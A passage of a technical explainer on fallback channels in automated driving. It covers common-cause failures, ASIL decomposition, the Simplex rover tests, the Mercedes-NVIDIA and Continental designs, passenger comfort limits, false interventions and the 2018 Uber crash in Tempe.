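The switching rules all depend on the fallback still working when the primary channel fails. If a loose plug cuts power to both channels in a bend, the car has no fallback and reaches the lane marking after 1.3 seconds. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single event or mistake disables both channels.

Even a small share of such failures outweighs all coincidences. Suppose each channel's electronics fail about once in 100,000 hours of driving (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), and a self-test reveals any failure within an hour (T = 1 hour). If a fraction β of the failures hits both channels, the car loses both at a rate of roughly

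λ_both = λ²T + βλ

The first term is the rate at which two unrelated failures occur within the same hour, 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the second term is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times as large. Better electronics in the fallback would barely lower the total, but a second power supply might lower it more.

### What the channels may share

Two channels in one car can never be completely separate, so the team lists everything they might share and decides what to duplicate. For the motorway assistant, the result could look like this:

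| Possible shared part | How it can defeat both channels | Choice for the motorway assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Low sun blinds the camera, so the network misses a car and the fallback loses the lane markings | The fallback has its own radar and a second, simple camera |
| Power supply | A blown fuse or broken cable switches off both | Separate fuses and cables, and a reserve that lasts for the 16-second stop |
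| Computer | A defective or overheated chip stops both | A small separate computer for the fallback and the monitor |
| Operating system | One bug freezes both programs | A small real-time system for the fallback, a different one for the network |
| Clock | A wrong time stamp puts obstacles in the wrong place | The fallback keeps its own time and rejects old readings |
| Map | After roadworks, both steer towards a lane that no longer exists | The fallback uses no map |
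| Brakes and steering | A failed actuator ignores commands from either channel | Shared, with the driver as backup |
| Development team | One misunderstanding ends up in both programs | Separate teams that agree only on the signals they exchange |
| Requirements | Both teams faithfully build the same omission | A separate review of the hazard list |

A team can overlook some shared parts because they are so ordinary. Both channels need the car's speed, which normally comes from wheel sensors. If that signal shows 30 m/s while the car is doing 33.3, the fallback starts braking at 67 metres instead of 81 and hits the stopped car at about 43 km/h. The radar can expose this error, because guardrails and signs ahead approach at the car's own speed. A clock error has a similar effect. If radar readings are 0.15 seconds older than their time stamps, every stationary object ahead is 5 metres closer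 than the fallback calculates, which uses up the braking rule's whole safety margin.

It is defensible for the two channels to share the brakes and steering at level 2 because the driver can still press the pedal and turn the wheel. At level 3, the car needs a second way to brake and steer. Many cars can already build brake pressure with either an electric booster or the stability control pump, and some steering motors have two sets of windings with separate electronics. The fallback benefits from this hardware only if its commands reach the second actuator by a separate route.

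Using separate teams to develop the two channels protects less against joint failure than using separate power supplies, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Separating the teams also does not correct errors in a specification they share. If the specification lists only vehicles as obstacles, both teams will build functions that ignore a fallen tree, even if they never speak to each other.

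The two channels can't be completely separate because the monitor has to receive the primary channel's commands. If a faulty primary channel sends thousands of messages a second over this link and the fallback's computer tries to process them all, the fallback may miss its deadlines. A buffer that holds only the latest command prevents this.

### ASIL decomposition

Under ISO 26262, independence allows a team to develop each channel less strictly than the hazard would otherwise demand. The standard calls this ASIL decomposition. In a level 3 version of the assistant, failing to brake for a stopped car would rate S3, E4 and C3, so the safety goal "brake in time for a stationary vehicle" gets ASIL D. Two independent parts can meet it in one of three combinations:

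- B(D) and B(D);
- C(D) and A(D);
- D(D) and QM(D).

If QM counts as zero and A to D count as one to four, each pair adds up to four. The letter in brackets records the original level, because the team must still test the combined system and demonstrate the channels' independence to level D.

Carmakers have a practical reason to use this rule. Stoffel (2025) explains in *On-Demand Triple Modular Redundancy for Autonomous Vehicles* that automotive chips fast enough for neural networks do not individually reach the safety level required for random hardware faults. Two lower-rated chips can reach it together.

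For a learned primary channel, the most natural split assigns D(D) to the fallback and QM(D) to the network. Even level B would require the team to trace requirements to code, which nobody can do for a network's parameters. This split applies the strictest process to a short, hand-written program instead. In the supervised version, a level C goal splits the same way, with C(C) for the fallback and QM(C) for the network.

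The split can be used only if each part can meet the original requirement by itself. The fallback can do so for a stopped car on a dry road, but not for a pedestrian, whom its radar cannot reliably detect. A team therefore cannot give the fallback D(D) for a goal about pedestrians and leave the network at QM(D). Anything both channels depend on, such as the switch between them and the brakes, keeps the full level D.

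The decomposition is valid only if the team shows that the two channels are independent. The team must rule out both common causes, such as the loose plug, and cascades, in which a fault in one channel spreads to the other, as when the network's program overwrites the fallback's memory. If it cannot rule out both, each channel, including the network, must meet the original level D.

Decomposition also does not change the limit for random hardware failures. For a level D goal, the standard's target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the whole system. The two channels in the opening calculation would have a rate of 10⁻⁷, ten times the target, even if each met its own reduced level.

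The argument works for missing braking, because either channel can brake, but it fails for unneeded braking, which either channel can cause alone. A QM network with full access to the brakes would therefore be unacceptable if the hazard analysis gave unneeded braking an ASIL. One remedy is a limiter on the fallback's computer that holds the primary channel's braking to 4 m/s² unless the radar confirms an obstacle. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², the gap then shrinks by only 9 metres. The drawback is that the car brakes less hard for a pedestrian whom only the camera has detected.

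These rules concern faults. ISO 21448 covers performance limitations and has no integrity levels to divide between channels. Two camera-based channels could satisfy every rule for a split into B(D) and B(D), run on separate computers, and still both miss the same car at night. For performance limitations, the team needs evidence of how often the fallback misses an obstacle that the network has also missed.

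### One computer or two

The fallback does not always need its own computer. A hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the chip beneath the operating systems, can divide one computer into partitions. Each partition gets its own processor cores, memory and connections, and a program in one partition cannot write to another's memory. This saves hardware but protects against fewer failures than a second computer does.

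| Event | One computer with two partitions | Two computers |
|---|---|---|
| The network's program crashes | Fallback continues | Fallback continues |
| The network overloads the memory connection | Fallback continues if the hypervisor reserves capacity for it | Fallback continues |
| The chip fails or overheats | Both channels stop | Fallback continues |
| The hypervisor has a bug | Both channels may stop | Does not arise |
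| A power cable breaks | Both channels stop | Fallback continues if it has its own supply |
| The link between the channels breaks | Unlikely within one chip | Fallback must treat the primary channel as failed |

One partitioned computer may be enough for a level 2 assistant, because a driver who is watching the road can take over when the chip fails, though perhaps too late in a bend. A level 3 car needs a second computer.

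When two computers do the same job and their results differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. Stoffel therefore starts the same calculation on a third, general-purpose computer only when the first two disagree. This identifies the faulty computer and keeps the full driving function available without a permanent third channel. In tests on a bench and in a heavy long-haul truck, the slowest case took 3.2 seconds. A car at 120 km/h covers 107 metres in that time, so something simpler has to hold the lane in the meantime.

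Stoffel's voters compare hashes, short fingerprints that match only if both computers have calculated exactly the same result. Like the majority votes that Simplex was meant to replace, this comparison protects against a defective chip but not against a mistake that every copy shares. With a fallback channel, the monitor always hands control to the simpler side when there is doubt, so disagreements do not need to be settled by majority vote.

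### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

The most detailed published trial of the one-computer design appears in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Nesti, Buttazzo and colleagues at Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. They put both channels on a single chip and separated them with a hypervisor named CLARE. The neural network ran under Linux in a "rich" partition. The simple controller and the monitor ran in a "safe" partition, which alone operated the motors. The network received sensor data and returned commands through memory that the hypervisor controlled. A crashed network therefore cannot move the motors, but if the safe partition crashes, a working network cannot move them either.

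Their first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright. Three processor cores ran the network's partition and one ran the safe partition, which used a small real-time operating system. The monitor combined the angles and speeds into an instability index, where 1 marked the edge of the estimated recoverable region. It switched to the simple controller when the index reached 1 and back to the network when it fell to 0.1. It also checked that the network kept sending new commands, and treated a late command as a network failure.

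Nesti and colleagues pushed the pendulum hard enough for the network to lose control of it. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which steadied the rod, and the network resumed. Each command had to arrive within 4 milliseconds. The slowest of 10,000 measured took 3.976 milliseconds, which does not prove that every command would meet the limit. The monitor checked only the current state, although a full guarantee would require predicting the next one. The researchers left the prediction out because time and computing capacity were short and the estimated region was cautious.

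The second machine was a four-wheeled rover with a lidar and a camera. It had to follow a 20-metre laboratory corridor, about 2 metres wide, with a right and a left turn. The monitor used three zones around the rover. In the outer two, the simple controller limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. There were three stress tests:

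| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Constant command close to the top speed of about 3 m/s, towards a wall | The zones slowed the rover and it stopped before the wall |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the moving rover | Stop command within one 0.1-second lidar cycle |
| Network's commands multiplied by two, to imitate an attack | The rover weaved, the zones limited its speed, and it finished the course without a stop |

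The researchers recorded no false or missed interventions. This supports the switching mechanism, but the tests provide little evidence about common causes of failure, because the two channels shared a lidar and parts of an operating system. The safe partition reduced the lidar's point cloud to three distances, which the network, the monitor and the simple controller all used. A lidar that measured every wall as too far away would have misled all three. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. Both of the rover's partitions also ran Ubuntu 22.04, with a stripped-down version on the safe side, so a bug in the core shared by both versions could have stopped both partitions.

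The researchers did not test a failure of the chip, power supply or clock. They imitated an attack through an input they had built in to scale the network's output, and they acknowledge that this may not be a proper cyberattack. The test showed that the simple controller can restrain a network that gives excessive commands, but not that the partition holds against a program that tries to break out of it. Three of the researchers hold equity or stocks in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

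A car at 120 km/h is 11 times as fast as the rover at its top speed and needs about 120 times the distance to stop at the same deceleration. During one lidar cycle, the rover travels 30 centimetres and the car 3.3 metres. The rover's network was small, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ran on ordinary processor cores. A driving network needs an accelerator, which moves far more data through the shared memory and makes isolation in time harder. Nesti and colleagues leave accelerated networks to future work. They also report that dividing the rover's ports between the partitions made design and debugging considerably more complicated, and a car has many more devices to divide.

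### Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA

The best-known design of this kind for customers' cars is MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, a level 2 assistant for whole journeys, including city traffic. Mercedes-Benz developed it with the chip company NVIDIA for Western markets. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI stack does the core driving in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, and a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. A stack is all the software that takes the car from sensor data to driving command.

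In January, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a driving system whose parts correspond closely to a primary channel, a fallback channel and a monitor. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the parts as the learned driving model Alpamayo, a "policy and safety evaluator", classical driving software and a safety operating system. According to Huang, quoted by TechInformed, the evaluator switches back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when confidence in a situation is low.

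NVIDIA's classical stack appears to be more complex than the motorway assistant's fallback, which only follows its lane and brakes. NVIDIA describes it as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", which suggests that it detects objects and plans paths. It may well contain neural networks, since classical planning can work from a list of objects that a network has detected. Certification would not rule this out, because it concerns how a company developed and checked the software. Neither company has published whether the classical stack has learned parts. If it does, and both stacks learned to recognise cars from similar images, both could miss the same cars.

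The companies have also not disclosed which sensors each stack uses, what confidence level triggers the switch, how long the switchover takes or how often it happens. The name "Halos" is ambiguous. According to Turing Post, it is NVIDIA's name for its whole safety programme, but in an interview it also referred to the classical stack alone.

Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, a product page from November 2026, describes ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors that feed one high-performance computer. Quartz reported that the car used a single NVIDIA Orin chip. If both stacks run on that chip, its failure stops both, leaving only the driver and any brake functions that run on other computers in the car as backup. That design makes sense for level 2, but the second stack then protects against the network's errors rather than against broken hardware.

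The planned level 4 S-Class, which is to drive without a supervising driver, goes further. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, lists redundant computers as well as cameras, radar and lidar, with both stacks again running in parallel. NVIDIA's reference design for this level uses two computers of the newer Thor type, according to Quartz. Rides are planned through Uber, and Mercedes-Benz (2026) also names the Chinese developer Momenta and the mobility provider Lumo as robotaxi partners. In October, Anderson (2026) reported in *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* that the carmaker was adopting NVIDIA's Drive AGX to help it reach level 4.

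For now, very few Western customers can use even the level 2 version. NVIDIA originally expected it on US roads by the end of 2026. In November, Bierenkoven reported in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* that selected owners in California would get early access in December and the rest of the country would follow in spring 2027. In Germany, selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich are due to start at the end of 2026, with orders from the first half of 2027, according to La Rocco in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*. Drivers in China already have a system of the same name, but Mercedes-Benz developed that one with Momenta, so their experience is not evidence about NVIDIA's two stacks. There is no public record yet of how the pair performs in customers' cars.

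### Continental's second control unit

The supplier Continental separated the two channels physically. Its *Just in Case* (2018) presents a design for highly automated motorway driving in which a second control unit, independent of the central one, can bring the car to a safe stop. The second unit also controls the airbags, so it already sits in a crashproof place and has an energy reserve. The fallback therefore gets its own computer and emergency power from a part that every car needs anyway.

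The two units monitor each other continuously. If one can no longer control the car or perform the stop, the other starts a safe stop, preferably on the hard shoulder. If there is no hard shoulder, or something blocks it, the car stops in its lane with hazard lights on or continues slowly until it finds a suitable place. Continental says it already used the architecture in Cruising Chauffeur, its function for automated motorway driving.

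In its announcement, Continental stresses that the second unit is completely independent of the first, but omits the details needed to judge this. The fallback must detect lanes and other vehicles to reach the shoulder, and Continental does not specify whether it has its own sensors. The company also gives no switchover time, test results or ASIL for either unit. Combining the fallback with the airbag controller creates a new dependence, because a fault in the driving program must not delay the airbags by even a few milliseconds. Continental says the design is meant to cover the functional failure of one path, and does not mention performance limitations.

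### How often two planners fail together

Measurements of joint failures are rare, but Mosaic provides one. In that system, a shared check tests the paths of a rule-based planner and a learned one. Le Large and colleagues report that the rule-based planner's path failed the check in 0.45 per cent of time steps and the learned planner's in 0.37 per cent. If the failures were independent, both would fail together in

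0.0045 × 0.0037 = 0.0000167

or 0.0017 per cent of steps. In a test with 166,806 steps, that is about three. Both paths actually failed in 197 steps (0.12 per cent), about seventy times as many.

Hard scenes explain much of the difference. When a vehicle turns across the road at the last moment, almost any path leads to a predicted collision, whichever planner produced it. In a simple model of this effect, 1.4 per cent of all steps are hard, and the planners fail only in those. The rule-based planner fails in 32 per cent of the hard steps and the learned one in 26 per cent, independently of each other. These figures reproduce all three measured rates. Two planners that share nothing, including code, can therefore still fail together about seventy times as often as the product of their separate failure rates predicts.

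The shared check adds to the effect because it applies the same constant-velocity forecast to both paths. If a car ahead is about to turn off, the forecast may wrongly predict that it will stay in the way, and the check then rejects both paths although one or both may be safe. The planners also received the same recorded objects, some of which did not exist. Part of the factor of seventy therefore comes from errors in the forecast and the data, not in the planners. The factor is also imprecise because neighbouring steps belong to the same scene. At ten steps a second, 197 steps are less than 20 seconds of driving, and a few long scenes could account for many of them.

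A team should therefore never estimate how often both channels fail by multiplying their separate failure rates. It needs to know how often the fallback fails when the primary channel has failed. Suppose the network misses one stopped car in 1,000 and the radar misses one in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one joint miss in 100,000. But if the radar misses a quarter of the cars that the network misses, as it might based on the planners' figures, both channels miss one car in 4,000.

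A camera and a fallback radar should fail together less often than two planners that work from the same list of objects, because low sun and darkness affect only the camera. Other situations affect both sensors. If the assistant follows a van at 120 km/h and the van swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, the van may have hidden that car from both sensors. The assisted car then travels 13 metres while the fallback confirms the radar echo and another 76 metres while braking to a stop. It can stop in time only if it was at least 89 metres, or 2.7 seconds, behind the van, however independent the two channels are.

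## What the fallback costs in comfort

A fallback can make a car less pleasant to ride in even if it never fails. While the fallback is driving, the car stays in its lane, keeps large gaps and may brake hard. The fallback may also take over when nothing is wrong. To avoid triggering it, the primary channel has to drive cautiously enough to stay inside the recoverable region. This caution affects every kilometre, whereas the fallback itself may drive for only a few seconds a month.

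### What passengers tolerate

Engineers describe the ride mainly by deceleration, jerk and time gap. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and people feel it as a jolt when the brakes engage. The time gap is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed, so 50 metres at 33.3 m/s is 1.5 seconds.

The usual reference is ISO 15622, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), the standard for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead. The standard requires the shortest time gap a driver can select to be at least 0.8 seconds, and at least one setting to lie between 1.5 and 2.2 seconds. At 120 km/h, the shortest setting keeps the car at least 27 metres behind the one ahead, and the normal setting keeps it 50 to 73 metres behind.

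The braking limits depend on speed. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) gives a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² at low speed, falling to 3.5 m/s² at high speed. *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) gives a maximum jerk of 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s and 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s. ISO members are reviewing a draft that will replace the 2018 edition of the standard, so these limits may change.

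The limits suit a comfort function, which under this standard does not have to react to stationary vehicles. An emergency brake could not work within them at 120 km/h. At a jerk of 2.5 m/s³, the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 3.5 m/s², and the car needs 182 metres to stop, which is more than the radar's 150-metre range. The looser limits at low speed do not make up the difference. *Impact of Acceleration/deceleration Limits on the String Stability of Adaptive Cruise Control* (2021) compares two settings of a cruise control approaching a stopped car. The car braked to a standstill with the larger deceleration limit, but with the tighter one it failed to brake in time and the driver had to take over at 10 m/s.

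It is unclear how well the limits reflect what people feel. *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) points out that an earlier cruise-control standard, since merged into ISO 15622, gave no empirical grounds for them. In the paper's own experiment at Delft University of Technology, 23 people sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform and rated 136 short movements, with peak accelerations of 0.4 to 2 m/s². For forward movements, the average limit for "so-so" was 1.23 m/s², and anything above 2.12 m/s² counted as "terrible". These limits were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward movements, which resemble braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones.

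These thresholds are probably too strict for a driver who can see the road, because the participants could not predict what each movement would be like and said afterwards that this was itself uncomfortable. The "terrible" limit is also an extrapolation, since it lies slightly above the strongest movement in the experiment. No movement lasted longer than about 2.5 seconds, while an emergency stop from 120 km/h takes more than four seconds. Movements with higher jerk were slightly less uncomfortable on average, but they were also the shortest, and de Winkel and colleagues do not rule out that jerk makes braking feel worse.

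*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) tested three braking patterns on 36 people in an automated Volkswagen Golf on a test track. The car slowed for bends, a speed limit and a stop sign, with peak decelerations of 1.0 to 1.5 m/s² and jerk of 0.3 to 1.0 m/s³. Each pattern averaged above 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the participants watched the road or played a game on a phone.

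Participants most often ranked first a braking pattern copied from a chauffeur, who lifted off the accelerator, let the car roll for about two seconds and then braked gently. Its lead over steady braking was not statistically significant. The car braked from at most 70 km/h with no other traffic, so the study shows what braking feels comfortable but not what people will accept when they can see a reason to brake harder.

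The table compares these findings with what the motorway assistant's fallback does.

| Manoeuvre | Deceleration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing from 120 to 80 km/h while the driver is warned | 1.1 m/s² | Within the range that Horn and colleagues' passengers rated comfortable |
| Final stop if the driver does not respond | 4 m/s² | Slightly above the cruise-control limit at high speed |
| Emergency stop | 8 m/s² | Nearly four times de Winkel and colleagues' limit for "terrible" |

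An emergency stop will always be unpleasant, and applying the brakes more gradually adds a lot to the stopping distance. With jerk capped at 2.5 m/s³, the car would take 3.2 seconds to reach a deceleration of 8 m/s² and would travel 50 metres further before stopping. A cap of 20 m/s³ adds only 7 metres, so it may be worth having if it prevents a violent jolt.

*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* found that sideways and turning movements affected comfort more than braking and accelerating did. If the car is half a metre off centre when the fallback takes over, aiming at a point 33 metres ahead causes a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², about the limit for "so-so" comfort. Aiming 50 metres ahead reduces this to 0.44 m/s² but returns the car to the centre more slowly, so the fallback should aim that far ahead only when the car is well clear of the lane marking and not drifting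 towards it.

The ban on lane changes is a minor nuisance at level 2. If the fallback takes over behind a lorry doing 80 km/h, the car stays behind it, but the driver can take the wheel and overtake.

### What the boundary demands of the primary channel

The harder the fallback can brake, the more closely the primary channel may follow. Behind another car doing 120 km/h, the minimum time gap is 2.8 seconds (95 metres) if the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² and 0.6 seconds (21 metres) if it brakes at 8 m/s².

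A fallback that brakes gently therefore makes the assistant less comfortable. It would have to step in while the time gap was still longer than 2.2 seconds, the longest setting in the standard's normal range. To avoid this, the primary channel would have to stay 95 metres back, and other drivers would keep moving into that space, each time putting the car inside the minimum gap again. A lane of such cars, each five metres long, would carry about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with about 2,200 at a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The fallback that brakes hard allows even the shortest permitted setting, 0.8 seconds.

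On wet roads, even the harder-braking fallback restricts the primary channel. If the fallback allows for a car ahead with much better grip, the minimum gap is 65 metres, or 2.0 seconds. Drivers then cannot choose the 1.5-second setting, which many would consider normal.

The primary channel also has to slow down early, which learned functions do not necessarily do. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studies driving functions that learn by trial and error in simulators. Because the simulators do not limit acceleration or jerk, the functions learn to avoid collisions by braking and steering at the last moment, far more abruptly than even aggressive human drivers do. Such a function can score well for safety in simulation, but in a car with a fallback it would keep driving up to the edge of the recoverable region and trigger a switchover each time.

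Rothenhäusler and colleagues' remedy is to offer the learned function only comfortable commands. The function chooses from a grid of 91 commands, which combine seven accelerations with 13 steering rates. They recalculate the comfortable range ten times a second and spread all 91 commands across it. Cutting excessive commands back to the comfortable limit works badly at high speed, because the comfortable steering range shrinks with the square of the speed. At 120 km/h it is a sixteenth of what it is at 30 km/h, so many different choices end up as the same command. In simulation, the recalculated grid kept violations of the comfort limits below 1 per cent, and the function navigated better than with the cut-off grid.

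The method doesn't affect the fallback's guarantee, because it changes only the primary channel. But a primary channel that can issue only comfortable commands cannot make an emergency stop, so the fallback has to handle every emergency, including those involving a pedestrian whom only the camera has detected. A team could avoid this by applying the comfort limits in normal driving and lifting them when the primary channel detects a danger.

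### Counting false interventions

A very small error rate can produce frequent interruptions because the monitor checks so often. If it makes f checks a second and each has a probability p of raising a false alarm, the number of false interventions per hour is

N = 3,600 × f × p

With ten checks a second and one false alarm per million checks, N is 0.036 per hour, or one false intervention in about 28 hours, which is 3,300 kilometres at 120 km/h. The table shows the results for other error rates, both for a driver who spends 300 hours a year on motorways and for a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive one hour a day.

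| False alarms per check | Time between false interventions | Per driver and year | Per day in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 108 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 11 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 100 million | 2,800 hours | 0.1 | 36 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 28,000 hours | 0.01 | 3.6 |

If each of these were an emergency stop, a rate of one in a million would be unacceptable, because the car would brake hard on a clear motorway eleven times a year, possibly with another vehicle close behind.

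The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, which is rarely true. A bridge that looks like an obstacle still looks like one a tenth of a second later. If a typical false alarm lasts two seconds, 20 false checks in a row make up a single intervention. The same share of false checks then means one intervention every 556 hours instead of every 28.

Repeated readings also help less when their errors are dependent. If false echoes occurred independently in one radar reading out of a hundred, the chance of getting the eight in ten that the motorway assistant requires would be about 4 in 10¹⁵, and they would almost never cause braking. But bridges and signs stay in place and can cause false echoes in successive readings, so one commuter's car may brake at the same gantry every morning while another driver never experiences a false intervention. A team therefore has to measure the rate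 of false interventions on real roads and record where each one happened, because the error rate of a single reading is a poor predictor of it.

Because real emergencies are rare, even a low rate of false interventions looks bad to the driver. If the fallback is needed once in 10,000 hours, one false intervention every 28 hours would mean about 360 false ones for each real one. A driver who experiences this may well learn to press the accelerator whenever the car brakes by itself, which would also cancel the intervention that was needed.

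### Unneeded braking on the road

There is little public evidence on how often cars brake unnecessarily. The best-known investigation covered 695,000 Teslas, but that figure is the number of cars, not incidents, so it gives no rate of unnecessary braking. The US regulator NHTSA opened the investigation in 2022 over unexpected deceleration and closed it in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Regulators also look for danger rather than annoyance, and drivers may dislike unnecessary braking even if it rarely causes a crash. NHTSA's current investigation of openpilot concerns the opposite error, crashes into stopped vehicles.

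Researchers at Otto von Guericke University ran a trial in Magdeburg, Germany, of a shuttle that stops when its sensor data are too unreliable. They fitted a small EasyMile EZ10 bus, which has eight lidars and two cameras, with software that estimates how reliable the data are. According to heise online's *Autonomous vehicles*, the software could correct some of the interference in moderate rain or snow. In heavy rain or snow, it often could not, and the shuttle made a controlled stop. Fog was easy to detect but hard to correct for. In places, dense vegetation blocked the sensors so badly that the shuttle could not continue safely.

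Christoph Steup, who led the project, said the system "preferred to be too cautious rather than too risky". *Autonomous Driving AI Pulls the Emergency Brake*, the university's account published by All About Industries, calls this a strong scientific result but also "a clear development mandate" for later operation. Neither article gives the number of stops or the share that a human driver would have considered unnecessary. The monitor was learned, so the trial did not test a hand-written fallback, but a simple one would involve the same trade-off between caution and risk.

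Passengers on a small shuttle may put up with an occasional stop in the rain. On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane during a downpour is an obstacle that other drivers see late and need longer to brake for. The motorway assistant should therefore ask the driver to take over while its sensors still work well enough to keep the car in its lane, and stop the car only if the driver does not respond.

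### The Uber crash in Tempe

Fear of unneeded braking contributed to a design that failed to brake for a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's automated driving system and an operator at the wheel. It also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but was switched off whenever Uber's system was controlling the car.

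*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, gives two reasons for this. Both systems' radars worked on the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems braked at once.

Uber's system could brake by itself, but the company had restricted it because of concerns about false alarms. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or 5 m/s³ of jerk. It then delayed braking for one second to check that the danger was real or let the operator take over, but didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise,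 it sounded an alarm and slowed down gradually. According to an earlier, preliminary report quoted in the Los Angeles Times (2018), emergency braking was disabled "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

Uber had some reason to worry, because other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash. The NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed unneeded braking.

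The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, waited one second and then sounded the alarm. The car hit her at 63 km/h. The operator's phone had been streaming a video for the whole trip, and the operator looked up only about a second before the impact.

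A rough calculation from the recorded speeds, ignoring any delay in the brakes, suggests that the car would have reached Herzberg at about 56 km/h if it had started braking as soon as the software recognised the danger, but with jerk still limited to 5 m/s³. With a limit of 20 m/s³, the speed would have been about 38 km/h. In those last 1.2 seconds, the jerk limit therefore made more difference to the impact speed than the one-second wait.

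Volvo later simulated what its emergency brake would have done, with 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The brake came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its path, and in the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and came from the brake's manufacturer, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research supports it. In that test, a standard XC90 approached a dummy pushing a bicycle and either avoided it or slowed considerably.

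Uber also simulated the crash, using its software from six months afterwards. This version identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at about 2.3 m/s², well within the cruise-control limit.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. It also concluded that switching off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it left Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber had resolved both obstacles to running the two systems together by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances.

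### Ways to recover comfort

Sachse, Müller and Krumbiegel note in *The challenge of using artificial intelligence in autonomous driving* that comfort and safety usually conflict in a driving function, and that a setting that is safe in one situation can raise the risk in another. A team that tunes the fallback for comfort therefore has to check how each change affects the guarantee.

The easiest improvement is to respond in stages. Suppose the radar first detects a possible obstacle at 150 metres and confirms it at 137. Without stages, the car continues at 120 km/h until the fallback brakes fully at 81 metres, 1.7 seconds later. With stages, the fallback warns the driver at 137 metres and brakes at 2 m/s². If nothing changes, it brakes fully after 2.4 seconds, by which time the car has slowed to 102 km/h and needs only 61 metres to stop. This gives the driver more time to react. If after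 one second the object turns out to be a bridge, the car has lost only 7 km/h, which the driver behind will barely notice.

These stages do not weaken the guarantee, because the last one still starts as soon as the remaining distance requires it. The first stage only uses time the car would otherwise have spent at full speed. Uber's one-second wait, by contrast, came after the system had established that only hard braking would help. If the motorway fallback waited one second at 81 metres, it would hit the stopped car at 77 km/h. The fallback should also brake fully when a collision is unavoidable, because a slower impact does less harm.

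The drawback is more frequent mild braking, because the first stage reacts to weaker evidence. The team therefore has to count this stage's false interventions separately and may set a looser limit for them than for emergency stops.

Better prediction can reduce both unneeded and late braking, but it can weaken the guarantee if it allows the fallback to brake later. For example, a list of known bridges could prevent unneeded braking at each one, but the fallback would then also ignore a car that had broken down under a bridge. If the primary channel instead uses prediction to ease off early, such as when the camera recognises brake lights far ahead, a wrong prediction does not weaken the guarantee.

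The same applies to assumptions about other drivers. If the team assumes that nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s², the gently braking fallback's minimum gap shrinks from 95 to 72 metres, or about 2.1 seconds, which is within the standard's normal range. But if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the assisted car hits it at about 49 km/h. The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true, so the team needs evidence of how often drivers brake harder than 6 m/s².

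Restricting where and when the assistant works preserves the guarantee. After the crash, Uber cut its maximum test speed from 72 to 40 km/h, removed the one-second wait and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, and it reported no increase in false alarms. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 29 metres to stop from 72 km/h but only 9 from 40 km/h, so at the lower speed it can wait longer for clear evidence before braking. Uber was testing on a single one-mile loop by then, so its results are weak evidence for other roads.

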